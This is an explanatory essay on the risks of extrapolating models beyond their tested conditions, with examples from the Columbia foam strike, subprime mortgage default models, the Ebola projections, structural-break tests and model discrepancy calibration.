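Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile was thick. Taken literally, this meant that the shuttle's aluminium frame would be exposed to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so they regarded it as a "conservative" tool. The equation also left out the bottom layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the rest.

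Crater was considered "conservative" because it predicted deeper damage than engineers measured in tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. They had no such comparison for pieces of 1,200 cubic inches, so they did not know whether Crater would overstate or understate the damage at that size, or by how much.

The model's error might also depend on the projectile's size. The engineers' slide listed V*, the velocity needed to break the coating, as varying with the projectile's volume or mass, and gave 200 feet per second for a piece of 3 cubic inches. If the foam hit a tile at 750 feet per second and an angle of 20 degrees, its velocity at right angles to the tile would be about 257 feet per second, only 57 above that V*. The true V* for a large block was unknown, but if it were 100 feet per second, the predicted depth would almost double.

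The argument from the dense bottom layer was better, because the layer is there no matter what hits the tile. But it supports only the claim that a tile resists more than the equation assumes. Nobody had measured whether the layer would stop a block of this size, which could strike several neighbouring tiles at once.

The engineers presented their analysis on a slide headed "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested afterwards that the heading should have mentioned that the models were irrelevant. NASA later adopted a standard for how engineers report a model's limits.

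The man who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it on this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved responsibility for the analysis from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers in California. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought those engineers might have warned against using Crater so far outside its limits.

### From ice to foam on the leading edge

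The front edge of the wing has panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a tough heat-resistant composite, instead of tiles. The engineers had a separate formula for these panels, similar to Crater. They had calibrated it in 1984, when ice seemed the only realistic threat to the panels, using ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels had to be.

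For Columbia, the formula predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's path had identified 15 possible strikes, one of which would have hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Taken at face value, the two results implied that this strike would make a hole in the wing. The team reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded, without a further calculation, that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. The new limit was exactly the angle of the one dangerous strike. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no other analysis of the panels.

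The foam was milder than the ice only in density. Solid ice weighs about 57 pounds per cubic foot, so one of the 1984 cylinders would have weighed about 0.07 pounds. But the foam weighed about 1.67 pounds, more than twenty times as much. The engineers could have calculated this from numbers they already had, and it would have shown that the foam was far outside the range of the ice tests, on the more damaging side.

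Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven of its crew. Investigators then fired foam blocks of the estimated weight from a gas gun at panels from other shuttles. A panel from Discovery developed a 5.5-inch crack. The next test used a panel from Atlantis, taken from the position where Columbia had most likely been hit. The block struck at 777 feet per second and left a hole about 16 by 17 inches. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reports that the hole in Columbia was probably smaller, 6 to 10 inches wide, because a larger one would have destroyed the shuttle before it reached Texas.

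The tests showed that foam could breach the leading edge, which many at NASA had doubted. They did not exactly test the 21-degree limit, because the block hit the Atlantis panel at 25.1 degrees, including 3 degrees to allow for the foam's spin. The accident also did not show whether Crater's predictions about the tiles were accurate, because the foam had hit a leading-edge panel. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board still found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for evaluating debris damage, and recommended models based on the physics of impacts.

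### Measuring distance in several inputs at once

Checking each input separately is quick and catches cases like Columbia's, but it misses unusual combinations. Suppose a model of electricity demand has two inputs, temperature and hours of sunshine, whose correlation in the test data is 0.9. A hot, sunny day might be 1.5 standard deviations above average on both inputs, and a hot, overcast day 1.5 above on temperature and 1.5 below on sunshine. Both days pass a range check, even though hot, overcast days were rare in the test data.

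Statisticians allow for this with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a departure as larger when it goes against the usual pattern. For two inputs with correlation c, the distance D from the centre of the data is given by

D² = (x² − 2cxy + y²) / (1 − c²)

The hot, sunny day is at a distance of 1.5 and the hot, overcast day at 6.7. If both inputs follow bell curves, about 31 percent of days are further out than the sunny one, but only about one in six billion is further out than the overcast one, so the model has in effect never been tested on such a day.

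The Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single cluster. If a power company tested its model only in midwinter and midsummer, a mild spring day would lie near the centre of the data and get a distance close to zero, although no test day resembled it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest test case instead of to the centre.

Ecologists have the same problem when they predict where a species could live after it spreads to a new continent or the climate changes. In 2010 Jane Elith and colleagues proposed a *similarity surface*, a map that scores each place by how well its conditions match the data behind the model. A variable outside the old range gets a negative score, equal in size to the overshoot as a percentage of that range. The place as a whole gets the score of its worst variable. The same rule would give Columbia's foam a score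 of −250 on diameter, because 6 inches is 4 inches beyond a range 1.6 inches wide. The method identifies the variable responsible, but it scores variables one at a time, so it would not flag the hot, overcast day.

Regulators also use such comparisons. Chemists often predict a substance's toxicity from its structure, using models fitted to substances already tested in laboratories. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed that such a model should have a defined *applicability domain*, the set of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. Under European chemicals law, a company can submit a model's prediction in place of a test only if the substance falls inside the model's domain. Modellers decide how to draw the domain's boundary, and the same chemical can fall inside it under one measure of distance and outside it under another.

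### Where to draw the line

Measuring how far new conditions are from the tested ones is of little use without a limit on how far is acceptable. Mapmakers, for example, often measure something like forest biomass at a few hundred places and use a model to fill in the rest of the map from satellite and climate data. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a rule for setting that limit on environmental maps. It defines an *area of applicability*, the part of the map where the model's measured accuracy should still hold.

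The method relies on *cross-validation*, in which the modeller splits the data into parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the others. The modeller also calculates a *dissimilarity index* for each place, using distances that measure how much the model's inputs differ rather than geographic distance. The index is the distance from the place to its nearest neighbour in the training data, divided by the average distance within the training data. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a place is outside the area of applicability if its index is higher than those of the cases used to test the model during cross-validation.

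In practice, the threshold excludes a few extreme values. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, gives it as the 75th percentile of the index in the training data plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.35.

The threshold therefore depends on how the modeller divides the data. If the measurements come in clusters and the modeller leaves out points at random, each omitted point has close neighbours in the training data. The test is easy and the model appears accurate, but the threshold is low, so the accuracy applies only to a small area. Leaving out whole regions makes the test harder and raises the threshold, so the measured accuracy is lower but applies to a larger area.

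A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how it is tested. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a map of forest biomass in central Africa whose model explained between 14 and 53 percent of the variation, depending on the evaluation method. For a global map of soil worms, the figure was 46 percent when modellers left out random points for testing and 19 percent when they left out regions.

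Leaving out whole regions is a harder test, but it isn't always the right one. When measurements are spread evenly over the map, it overstates the model's error, because the model will never have to predict so far from its data. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend dividing the data so that the distances from test points to training data match those from forecast locations to the measurements.

They also tested this on a real extrapolation, using simulated forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin so that they knew the true value everywhere. They trained models with 28 inputs on samples from the simulation. When the sample came from one region and the forecast covered another, every form of cross-validation overestimated the models' accuracy, including the form they recommend, because no division of the old data could reproduce conditions as unfamiliar as those in the new region. When they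 counted only the predictions inside the area of applicability, the estimated accuracy came closer to the true accuracy. The method identified places where the accuracy estimate did not apply, but it gave no other estimate for them.

### Whether the stated uncertainty grows outside the range

Statistical models often give each prediction an interval that should contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 90 or 95 percent. The share of intervals that actually contain it is their *coverage*. Intervals don't reliably widen outside the training range, so a forecaster can't judge the danger from the model's output alone and needs to measure separately how far the new conditions are from that range.

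Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, tried four methods for producing intervals on a simple artificial curve. They trained each method on the middle of the curve and then computed 95 percent intervals along its whole length. All four had close to the intended coverage inside the training range, but none did when the points outside it were included. The four methods' intervals agreed where there was data but differed visibly outside the training range, because there an interval depends mainly on the assumptions built into the method.

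One of the methods, *conformal prediction*, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It measures a model's errors on data held back from training and makes the intervals wide enough to cover, say, 95 percent of them. The guarantee holds if new cases come from the same source as the held-back data. Extrapolation breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies, just as Crater could no longer be assumed conservative for the foam that struck Columbia.

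Prediction intervals can fail almost completely when conditions fall outside the range of the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested predictions of heating load for buildings with one level more glazing than any in the training data. For five of the methods, the intervals contained the true value only 2 to 4 percent of the time. Predictions from models built from decision trees stay constant beyond the range of their training data, so the predictions and their intervals did not change while the actual heating load kept rising with the glazing.

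A *Gaussian process*, a method whose intervals widen with distance from the data, did better on coverage. In a test on naval data, the intervals from one version contained every target point, but they were twice as wide as the range of the targets, which the paper calls "a correct but useless statement". A setting called the kernel controls how the intervals widen, and the training data can't show which kernel is right outside their own range. The kernel that performed best on held-out data from within the training range wasn't the one that behaved well outside it.

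Small extrapolations can still be reliable. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) describes a model of how a material responds to being deformed. Its predictions and uncertainty intervals stayed reliable somewhat beyond the largest deformation in the training data, and the intervals became too narrow only at very large deformations.

*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) reports a more hopeful result with a method that widens its intervals according to each case's distance from the training data. In tests, the intervals remained about as reliable far from the data as near it, which is an improvement on intervals that ignore distance. But the method needs a rule for how quickly *model discrepancy*, the gap between even the best-fitting version of a model and reality, grows with distance. That rule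 is also a model, so a forecaster has to ask whether it holds at distances where nobody has checked it.

### What distance leaves out

Columbia's managers looked for a similar past case. Three months earlier, a piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank during a launch of Atlantis, which returned safely. That piece had a volume of about 240 cubic inches, a fifth the size of Columbia's but far closer to it than anything in the Crater tests. In one log entry during Columbia's flight, the two pieces were described as similar in size. But the Atlantis piece had hit a ring on one of the booster rockets, and Columbia's had hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that the managers did not examine this difference.

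Any distance calculated from the foam's size, density and speed would have had the same flaw, because it would have left out what the foam hit. Linnenbrink and colleagues describe a similar problem with maps. If a model lacks an important input, a new region can resemble the training locations on every input the model has and still differ fundamentally from them.

Adding every available variable doesn't solve the problem. If the calculation included the launch date and the crew's names, every flight would be far from every other. A forecaster could weight the inputs by how much they matter to the fitted model, but those weights come from the old conditions. Diameter would have got little weight in tests where it hardly varied, however much it mattered at 6 inches. Someone has to decide which variables to compare, using knowledge of what causes the outcome.

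Distance from the tested range also doesn't directly show whether the same mechanism is at work. Crater predicts the depth of the hole a projectile bores into one tile. When investigators fired foam at the panel from Discovery, the block pushed in the panel's face and opened a slit beside the neighbouring seal, which tore the foam and trapped pieces of it. In earlier trials on fibreglass copies, instruments had recorded high stresses across three adjacent panels. Crater has no term for any of these effects, so more accurate inputs would not have helped. Under the OECD's principles, a toxicity model should have an applicability domain and, where possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

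A model can also be wrong about cases in the middle of its tested range after a *structural break*, which is a change in the relationship between variables rather than in their values. Measures of distance between inputs will not show the break, because they compare only the inputs' values.

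## Testing whether the relationships themselves have changed

In both 1998 and 2006, American lenders gave mortgages to people with a credit score of 600 and a 10 percent deposit. A model that predicts default from credit scores and deposits gives the same risk for both years' borrowers, and both would pass any check on the inputs. But the 2006 borrowers were much more likely to default. A forecaster can detect a structural break like this from outcomes observed after it. Without such outcomes, the forecaster needs another reason to believe that the relationship will hold or change.

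### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave economists a general reason to expect breaks. The large economic models then in use contained a *Phillips curve*, an equation relating inflation to unemployment. In the data behind them, unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation. Simulations with these models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

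Suppose that unemployment is normally 6 percent, and that each point of inflation people did not expect lowers it by half a point, because firms mistake the general rise in prices for extra demand and hire more workers. While people expect 2 percent inflation, the data fit the line

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The line predicts that 4 percent inflation will bring unemployment down to 5 percent. If the government holds inflation at 4 percent, the prediction is right at first. Then people come to expect 4 percent inflation, and unemployment returns to 6 percent. A range check could miss this problem because 4 percent inflation may have occurred many times in the old data. The line leaves out expected inflation, which the policy itself changes.

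Lucas made a general argument against simulating a new policy with numbers estimated from past data and held fixed. Those numbers summarise people's decisions about spending, hiring and prices, which they made with some expectation of what policy would be. A lasting change in policy changes that expectation, and therefore the numbers.

Even when people's underlying habits stay the same, a fitted relationship can change. Lucas used Friedman's theory of consumption, in which people spend a fixed share k of their long-run income and ignore temporary ups and downs. A forecaster who sees only current income, and fits a line relating it to spending, gets a slope of

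k × L / (L + T)

where L is the variance of long-run income and T is the variance of the temporary part. If k is 0.9 and L is four times T, the slope is 0.72. If incomes become less steady, so that T equals L, the slope falls to 0.45.

Lucas took some habits of economic forecasters as signs that the relationships in their models were drifting. They rarely checked their equations against data from 1929 to 1946, although more data would always help if the relationships were stable. They also re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had erred in one direction for a while, they shifted its constant to compensate. Lucas did not blame them, because the adjustments worked. The actual forecasts made with the Wharton model, for example, were more accurate than those from its published equations. But the record of a model that forecasters keep adjusting is evidence about its forecasts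 for the next few quarters, and provides little evidence about the effects of a policy held for ten years.

Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. How far and how fast a relationship shifts after a policy change has to be measured. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed its policy to bring down inflation. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. This difference could be because bond traders can change their prices within minutes, while wage contracts may run for years.

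The Phillips curve has shifted considerably over longer periods. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used annual data for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the process generating inflation changed. The two major shifts coincided with the abandonment of the gold standard in 1914 and the break-up of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. A change of policy is therefore a good reason to doubt a fitted relationship, but the forecaster can't infer the size or date of the shift from it.

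### Mortgages that lenders expected to sell

Lucas's argument also applies when private incentives change. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied about 2.9 million subprime mortgages that lenders issued from 1997 to 2006 and then sold to investors. Standard default models, including those behind the mortgage securities that rating agencies misjudged, used only *hard information*. This is information that a lender can document and pass on, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. A loan officer can also collect *soft information*, which an outsider can't verify. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, the University of Michigan's summary of the study, gives examples such as the borrower's job security and any large upcoming expenses.

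A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find these things out. If it sells the loan, the price depends only on the hard information, because the buyer can't check anything else. The lender would only lose a sale by turning away a risky borrower who has a good credit score. The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold as securities rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

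The interest rates on new loans suggest that lenders responded to this incentive. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50 percent in 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information matters most.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model uses the hard information and the terms of the loan to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within two years. They then applied it to later loans without changing its coefficients. The predicted rate in the table is the actual rate minus the average error they report.

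| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2006, the predicted rate fell by more than a third while the actual rate doubled. The predicted rate probably fell partly because average credit scores rose from 611 to 636, which made borrowers look safer on paper. The true gap for 2006 was larger than the measured one because the data ended in May 2008, before some of that year's loans were two years old.

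Models usually do worse on a later year than on the years used to fit them, so Rajan and colleagues repeated the exercise within the early period. They used data from earlier years to predict defaults for 1999 and 2000 on loans with little documentation. The errors were 0.9 and 1.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the later period, errors were also larger for loans with little documentation than for fully documented ones, as one would expect if lenders had stopped collecting soft information. When the model for each type of loan was fitted to all earlier years, the errors for 2006 were 20.1 points for loans with little documentation and 9.8 points for fully documented ones.

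House prices are a serious rival explanation for the 2006 error, but they can't account for the errors on loans made up to 2004, because the national price index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Refitting the model with all loans up to 2005 reduced the 2006 error from 25.5 points to 15.1. Adding the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which nobody could have known in advance, reduced it to 6.1. The remaining 6.1 points may not all be due to lenders' incentives, because the refitted model's estimate of the effect of house prices came mostly from years when prices rose, and applying it to a fall was itself an extrapolation.

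In the published version of their paper, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig say that lenders have an incentive to make loans that rate well on the characteristics investors see, even when other characteristics suggest a worse borrower. On this account, the model's inputs became worse predictors partly because investors relied on them.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubted that the sale of loans fully explained the models' failures. In data on millions of mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, default models remained unstable even after the private market for mortgage securities collapsed around 2008. A model fitted to loans from 2009 overpredicted defaults on home-purchase loans from 2015 by 42 percent, even when it included the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment. In the model fitted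 to 2007 loans, borrowers with no deposit were roughly 18 percentage points more likely to default than those with a deposit of over 40 percent. In the model fitted to 2016 loans, the difference was about 0.9 points for home-purchase loans. A more flexible machine-learning method usually did worse than the standard one.

Kiefer and Mayock attribute the instability to a changing link between what lenders know about borrowers when they make a loan and the events that later push those borrowers into default, such as a fall in house prices. Their results show that default models can fail without a boom in loan sales, but do not establish how much loan sales contributed before 2007.

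The two studies also differ on the use of old data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make a model worse by mixing periods in which the relationship differed. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting the standard model to a mix of economic conditions generally made it more stable. A mix should help if it includes conditions similar to those being forecast. But the data from the late 1990s contained no period in which lenders sold 85 percent of their subprime loans.

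### The Ebola projections

Forecasters sometimes assume that behaviour will stay the same in order to persuade people to change it. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) gives about 8,000 cases by 30 September and about 550,000 by 20 January 2015, "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". Correcting for unreported cases raised these figures to 21,000 and 1.4 million.

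The World Health Organization's case counts for the two countries were about 6,000 at the end of September and about 18,800 around 20 January. The January projection was therefore 29 times the number of reported cases.

Growth from 8,000 to 550,000 cases in 112 days means doubling about every 18 days. If cases had doubled every 30 days instead, the January total would have been about 106,000, less than a fifth of the projection. The projection depended heavily on the assumption about behaviour because behaviour determines the doubling time.

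CDC presented the 550,000 as a worst case, not as what it expected to happen. Its report also had a best case, in which the epidemic had almost ended by 20 January. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reports that CDC's director was optimistic that the worst case would not come true. In January, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier estimates were of what could happen if nothing were done, and listed what people had done since, including building treatment units, supplying home care kits and educating communities.

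The projection assumed an epidemic without a response. Because there was a response, the outcome neither confirmed nor refuted the projection. The closest thing to a direct test was the figure for 30 September, which was about a third too high, though behaviour may already have been changing by then. Comparing the worst case with the best case was useful to a government deciding whether to send help, but 550,000 was the wrong number for a hospital planner estimating how many beds to have ready in January, who also needed a forecast of the response.

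The condition was doubtful even without foreign help, because people who see their neighbours die are likely to avoid the sick and change how they bury the dead. Constant behaviour therefore becomes less plausible as cases rise from thousands to hundreds of thousands. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a model from the same period that let hospitalisation, the exposure of health workers and safe burial change over time. CDC itself left Guinea out of its first projections because growth there was too uneven to extrapolate with confidence, according to its *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*.

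### Statistical tests for a break

Once outcomes from after a suspected break are available, a test can show whether the change is larger than chance would produce. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published one for a break at a known date, such as the day a law took effect. The forecaster fits the equation to the data before the date, to the data after it, and to all the data together, and adds up the squared errors each time. The test statistic is

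F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

where S is the sum for all the data together, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the separate periods, k is the number of coefficients, and n is the number of observations. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line, which has two coefficients, to 40 quarters of data. If S is 150 and S₁ + S₂ is 100, then F is 9. In a stable relationship with random errors of constant size, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5 percent of the time, so this is strong evidence of a break.

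Chow's test needs enough data after the break to fit the equation again, though Chow also gave a version for cases with too little. The test also assumes that the forecaster chose the break date without looking at the data. If the forecaster instead tests the point where a chart seems to bend, such as a chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, the test will too often find a break in a stable series. In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews worked out the higher thresholds for statistical significance needed when searching over many dates.

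If the date of a possible change is unknown, the forecaster can use the *cumulative-sum test*, which the statisticians Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed in 1975. At each step, the forecaster fits the model to the data so far, forecasts the next observation, and adds the error, in standard deviations, to a running total. If the relationship is stable, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. If the model starts to err in one direction, the total drifts until it crosses a line that a stable relationship would cross only 5 percent of the time.

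The test can take years to detect a break. Suppose a model predicts a constant average over 100 months of data, and the true average shifts by one standard deviation halfway through. At that point, the line that the running total of errors must cross is about 19 standard deviations from zero and still rising. Each month adds at most one standard deviation to the total on average, and less as the refitted model absorbs the shift, so the total typically takes about three years to cross the line. The test can miss a break altogether if the new errors go in both directions and cancel out. A forecaster who repeats the test every month needs lines further from zero to avoid false alarms, which delays the warning further.

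In 2009, the economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a test based on forecasts instead of coefficients, which compares a model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. If the average squared error was 1.0 on the old data and is 1.6 on the new, the average "surprise loss" is 0.6, and the test shows whether chance could explain it. If chance can't, they call the result a forecast breakdown. They found one in Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation and linked it partly to changes in the Federal Reserve's policy, much as Lucas would have expected. The forecaster doesn't need to know when a break occurred but does need a run of forecasts whose outcomes are known, so the test suits what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks.

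Waiting for mortgage outcomes was expensive because lenders kept issuing loans in the meantime. The two-year default rate for loans issued in 2004 could not be fully measured until the end of 2006. By then lenders had issued another 1.4 million loans, nearly half of all the loans in the study by Rajan and colleagues. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, after the market had begun to collapse.

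A forecaster who has an idea of how the relationship might change can look for early signs. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2004. Anyone with the loan data could have calculated these shares as soon as lenders issued the loans, before any borrower defaulted. The increase could also have meant that credit scores had become more accurate, but it would have been a reason to check whether loan officers were still asking about borrowers' jobs.

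### Adjusting a result for a different population

Sometimes a forecaster can correct for a difference between the old conditions and the target, provided the difference is of the right kind. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible for causal effects, and call the property *transportability*. Suppose a trial in one city finds that a treatment raises the share of patients who recover by 10 percentage points among people under 50 and by 2 points among older people. If 80 percent of the city's patients are under 50, the average effect there is

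0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points

In a second city, only 30 percent of patients are under 50. The *transport formula* keeps the effect within each group and replaces the mix:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points

In general, the effect in the target population is the average of the effects in each group, weighted by each group's share of that population. Estimating the effect in the second city therefore requires only a count of its patients by age, not another trial.

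The formula assumes that the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities. If younger patients in the second city gain only 5 points, perhaps because they arrive at hospital later, the true effect there is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2, or 2.9 points. Nothing in the first city's trial or in the second city's age records would show the error.

The forecaster also has to choose the right groups. Suppose the trial recorded whether patients spoke a second language instead of their age, and found an effect of 10 points among those who did and 2 among the rest. Language skill does not change the treatment's effect, but in the first city younger people are more likely to have it. If the second city has the same ages and fewer speakers only because its schools teach languages less, the effect there is still 8.4 points. Reweighting by language would wrongly reduce it to 4.4. Pearl and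 Bareinboim therefore require a diagram of what causes what, marked to show where the two populations may differ, before they apply any formula.

Rajan and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their default model, but to predict defaults rather than estimate a causal effect. They applied the 1997 to 2000 default rates for each kind of borrower to the mix of borrowers in 2006. The predicted default rate was far too low because default rates had changed among borrowers with the same recorded characteristics.

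A trial in the target population can test whether the effect within a group is the same there, but a small trial may be too imprecise to show this. With 100 treated and 100 untreated patients under 50, about half of whom recover, the standard error of the measured effect is about 7 points, so the trial could not reliably distinguish an effect of 10 points from one of 5. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,250 patients in each arm.

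## Rehearsing the extrapolation on cases whose outcome is known

The closest substitute for a trial in conditions that don't exist yet is a rehearsal. The forecaster sets aside the most extreme cases on record, fits the model to the milder ones, and forecasts the extreme cases as if their outcomes were unknown. To rehearse forecasting a flood larger than any so far, the forecaster would set aside the largest recorded floods. Modellers more often set aside a random sample, which is too easy a test here, as it was for the environmental maps.

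### Holding out the extremes

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, describes a machine simple enough to rehearse on by hand. The model of it is y = βx, where x is the effort someone puts in, y is the work that comes out, and β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some of the work to friction, so its output is actually

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

With β at its true value of 0.65, the model is nearly right at low effort and increasingly wrong at high effort.

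Suppose a forecaster has plenty of accurate observations at efforts up to 4 and wants to know the output at 6. Fitting the model to all the observations gives a β of 0.565. Testing the model on a random held-out sample would be reassuring, because the errors would be at most about 0.1 and would go in both directions. To rehearse the extrapolation, the forecaster fits the model only to observations at efforts up to 2, which gives a β of 0.605, and forecasts the outputs for the rest. The last row of the table is the real forecast.

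| Fitted to efforts up to | Effort | Forecast | Actual output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 2% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 1.70 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.42 | 2.17 | 12% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.39 | 3.00 | 13% |

The predictions in the rehearsal are all too high, and the error grows with effort. The 12 percent error at the highest effort rehearsed is a fair guide to the error in the real forecast. The rehearsal works here because friction increases smoothly. If the machine jammed at an effort of 5, no rehearsal on efforts up to 4 would show it.

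A rehearsal is most useful when it extrapolates at least as far beyond the tested range as the real forecast does, by whatever measure of distance suits the problem. The rehearsal above doubled the effort, while the real forecast raised it by half. Many records cover too narrow a range for this, so a rehearsal on them can test only part of that distance.

Writing down the ranges makes such a gap obvious. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating separately the conditions in which modellers calibrate, validate and apply a model. In its example, a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, the modellers calibrate on the speed of the glacier's surface and validate on a decade of changes at its grounding line, where the ice begins to float. They then forecast a different quantity, the glacier's mass, over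 about seventy-five years to 2100.

The forecaster should choose the scoring rules before looking at the held-out cases, and should use only figures that were available at the time, because agencies later revise their statistics. A forecaster who adjusts the model after a bad score has turned the held-out cases into calibration data and needs new cases for the next test.

The score should include the average error, its direction, and how often the intervals contain the actual outcome. Out of twenty 95 percent intervals, about one should miss. If the forecasts are independent, the probability of four or more missing by chance is less than 2 percent. But forecasts for successive days are rarely independent, since a single wrong assumption can make them all inaccurate.

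The last part of the score is a comparison with a simple benchmark, such as a forecast that next week will be like this week. *Take models off the table*, a London School of Economics research summary, recommends making such comparisons to find out when a complex model adds nothing and a decision would go better without it.

### Model discrepancy

For O'Hagan's machine, collecting more data after a failed rehearsal and refitting the model only increases confidence in the wrong answer. With 11 observations at efforts up to 4, the estimate of β was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, about three standard deviations from the true value of 0.65. With 91 observations, it was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations from the true value. The estimate also depends on where the observations lie. Unlimited data would give 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529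 for efforts from 2 to 6, although the machine's efficiency is the same in both ranges.

Ignoring model discrepancy, the gap between the model and reality that remains at every value of β, can make estimates and predictions biased and overconfident. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used the machine to show this.

The effect can be severe when the forecast is of a peak. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.2, reached a little after time 2. He fitted a curve of slightly the wrong shape to 91 readings. When the readings stopped at time 1, the forecast peak was 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. When they continued to time 2, it was 14.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The second forecast was much closer, but its standard deviation had shrunk faster than its error.

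Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed estimating the discrepancy along with the model's free numbers. Each observation is then the sum of three terms:

observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy can differ from one set of conditions to another. A Gaussian process represents it and follows the data where there are any. For the machine, this gives correct predictions within the range of the observations, and more data improves them.

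Outside that range the correction does not help much, because the data don't determine how much of the output to attribute to efficiency and how much to the correction. At an effort of 4, the machine's output is 2.17. That could be an efficiency of 0.65 with a correction of −0.43, or an efficiency of 0.5 with a correction of +0.17. A correction can be chosen for either efficiency at every effort in the data, so both fit perfectly. Far from the data, the estimated correction fades to zero, and the forecast is just efficiency times effort. At an effort of 20 the two efficiencies give forecasts of 13 and 10, when the real output would be 6.5.

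Knowing what causes the error can settle the division. Friction takes nothing from the machine's output at zero effort and takes more as effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the machine's true efficiency only when they gave the correction a realistic shape like this. To extrapolate, the forecaster also has to know how the correction behaves beyond the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". Such knowledge can be hard to get even within the range of the data, as *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) points out about the conditions used for the machine.

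As a rule of thumb, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern instead of looking random. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) advises forecasters to assume that such a term can correct a model's predictions, but that correcting the model's parameter estimates is much harder.

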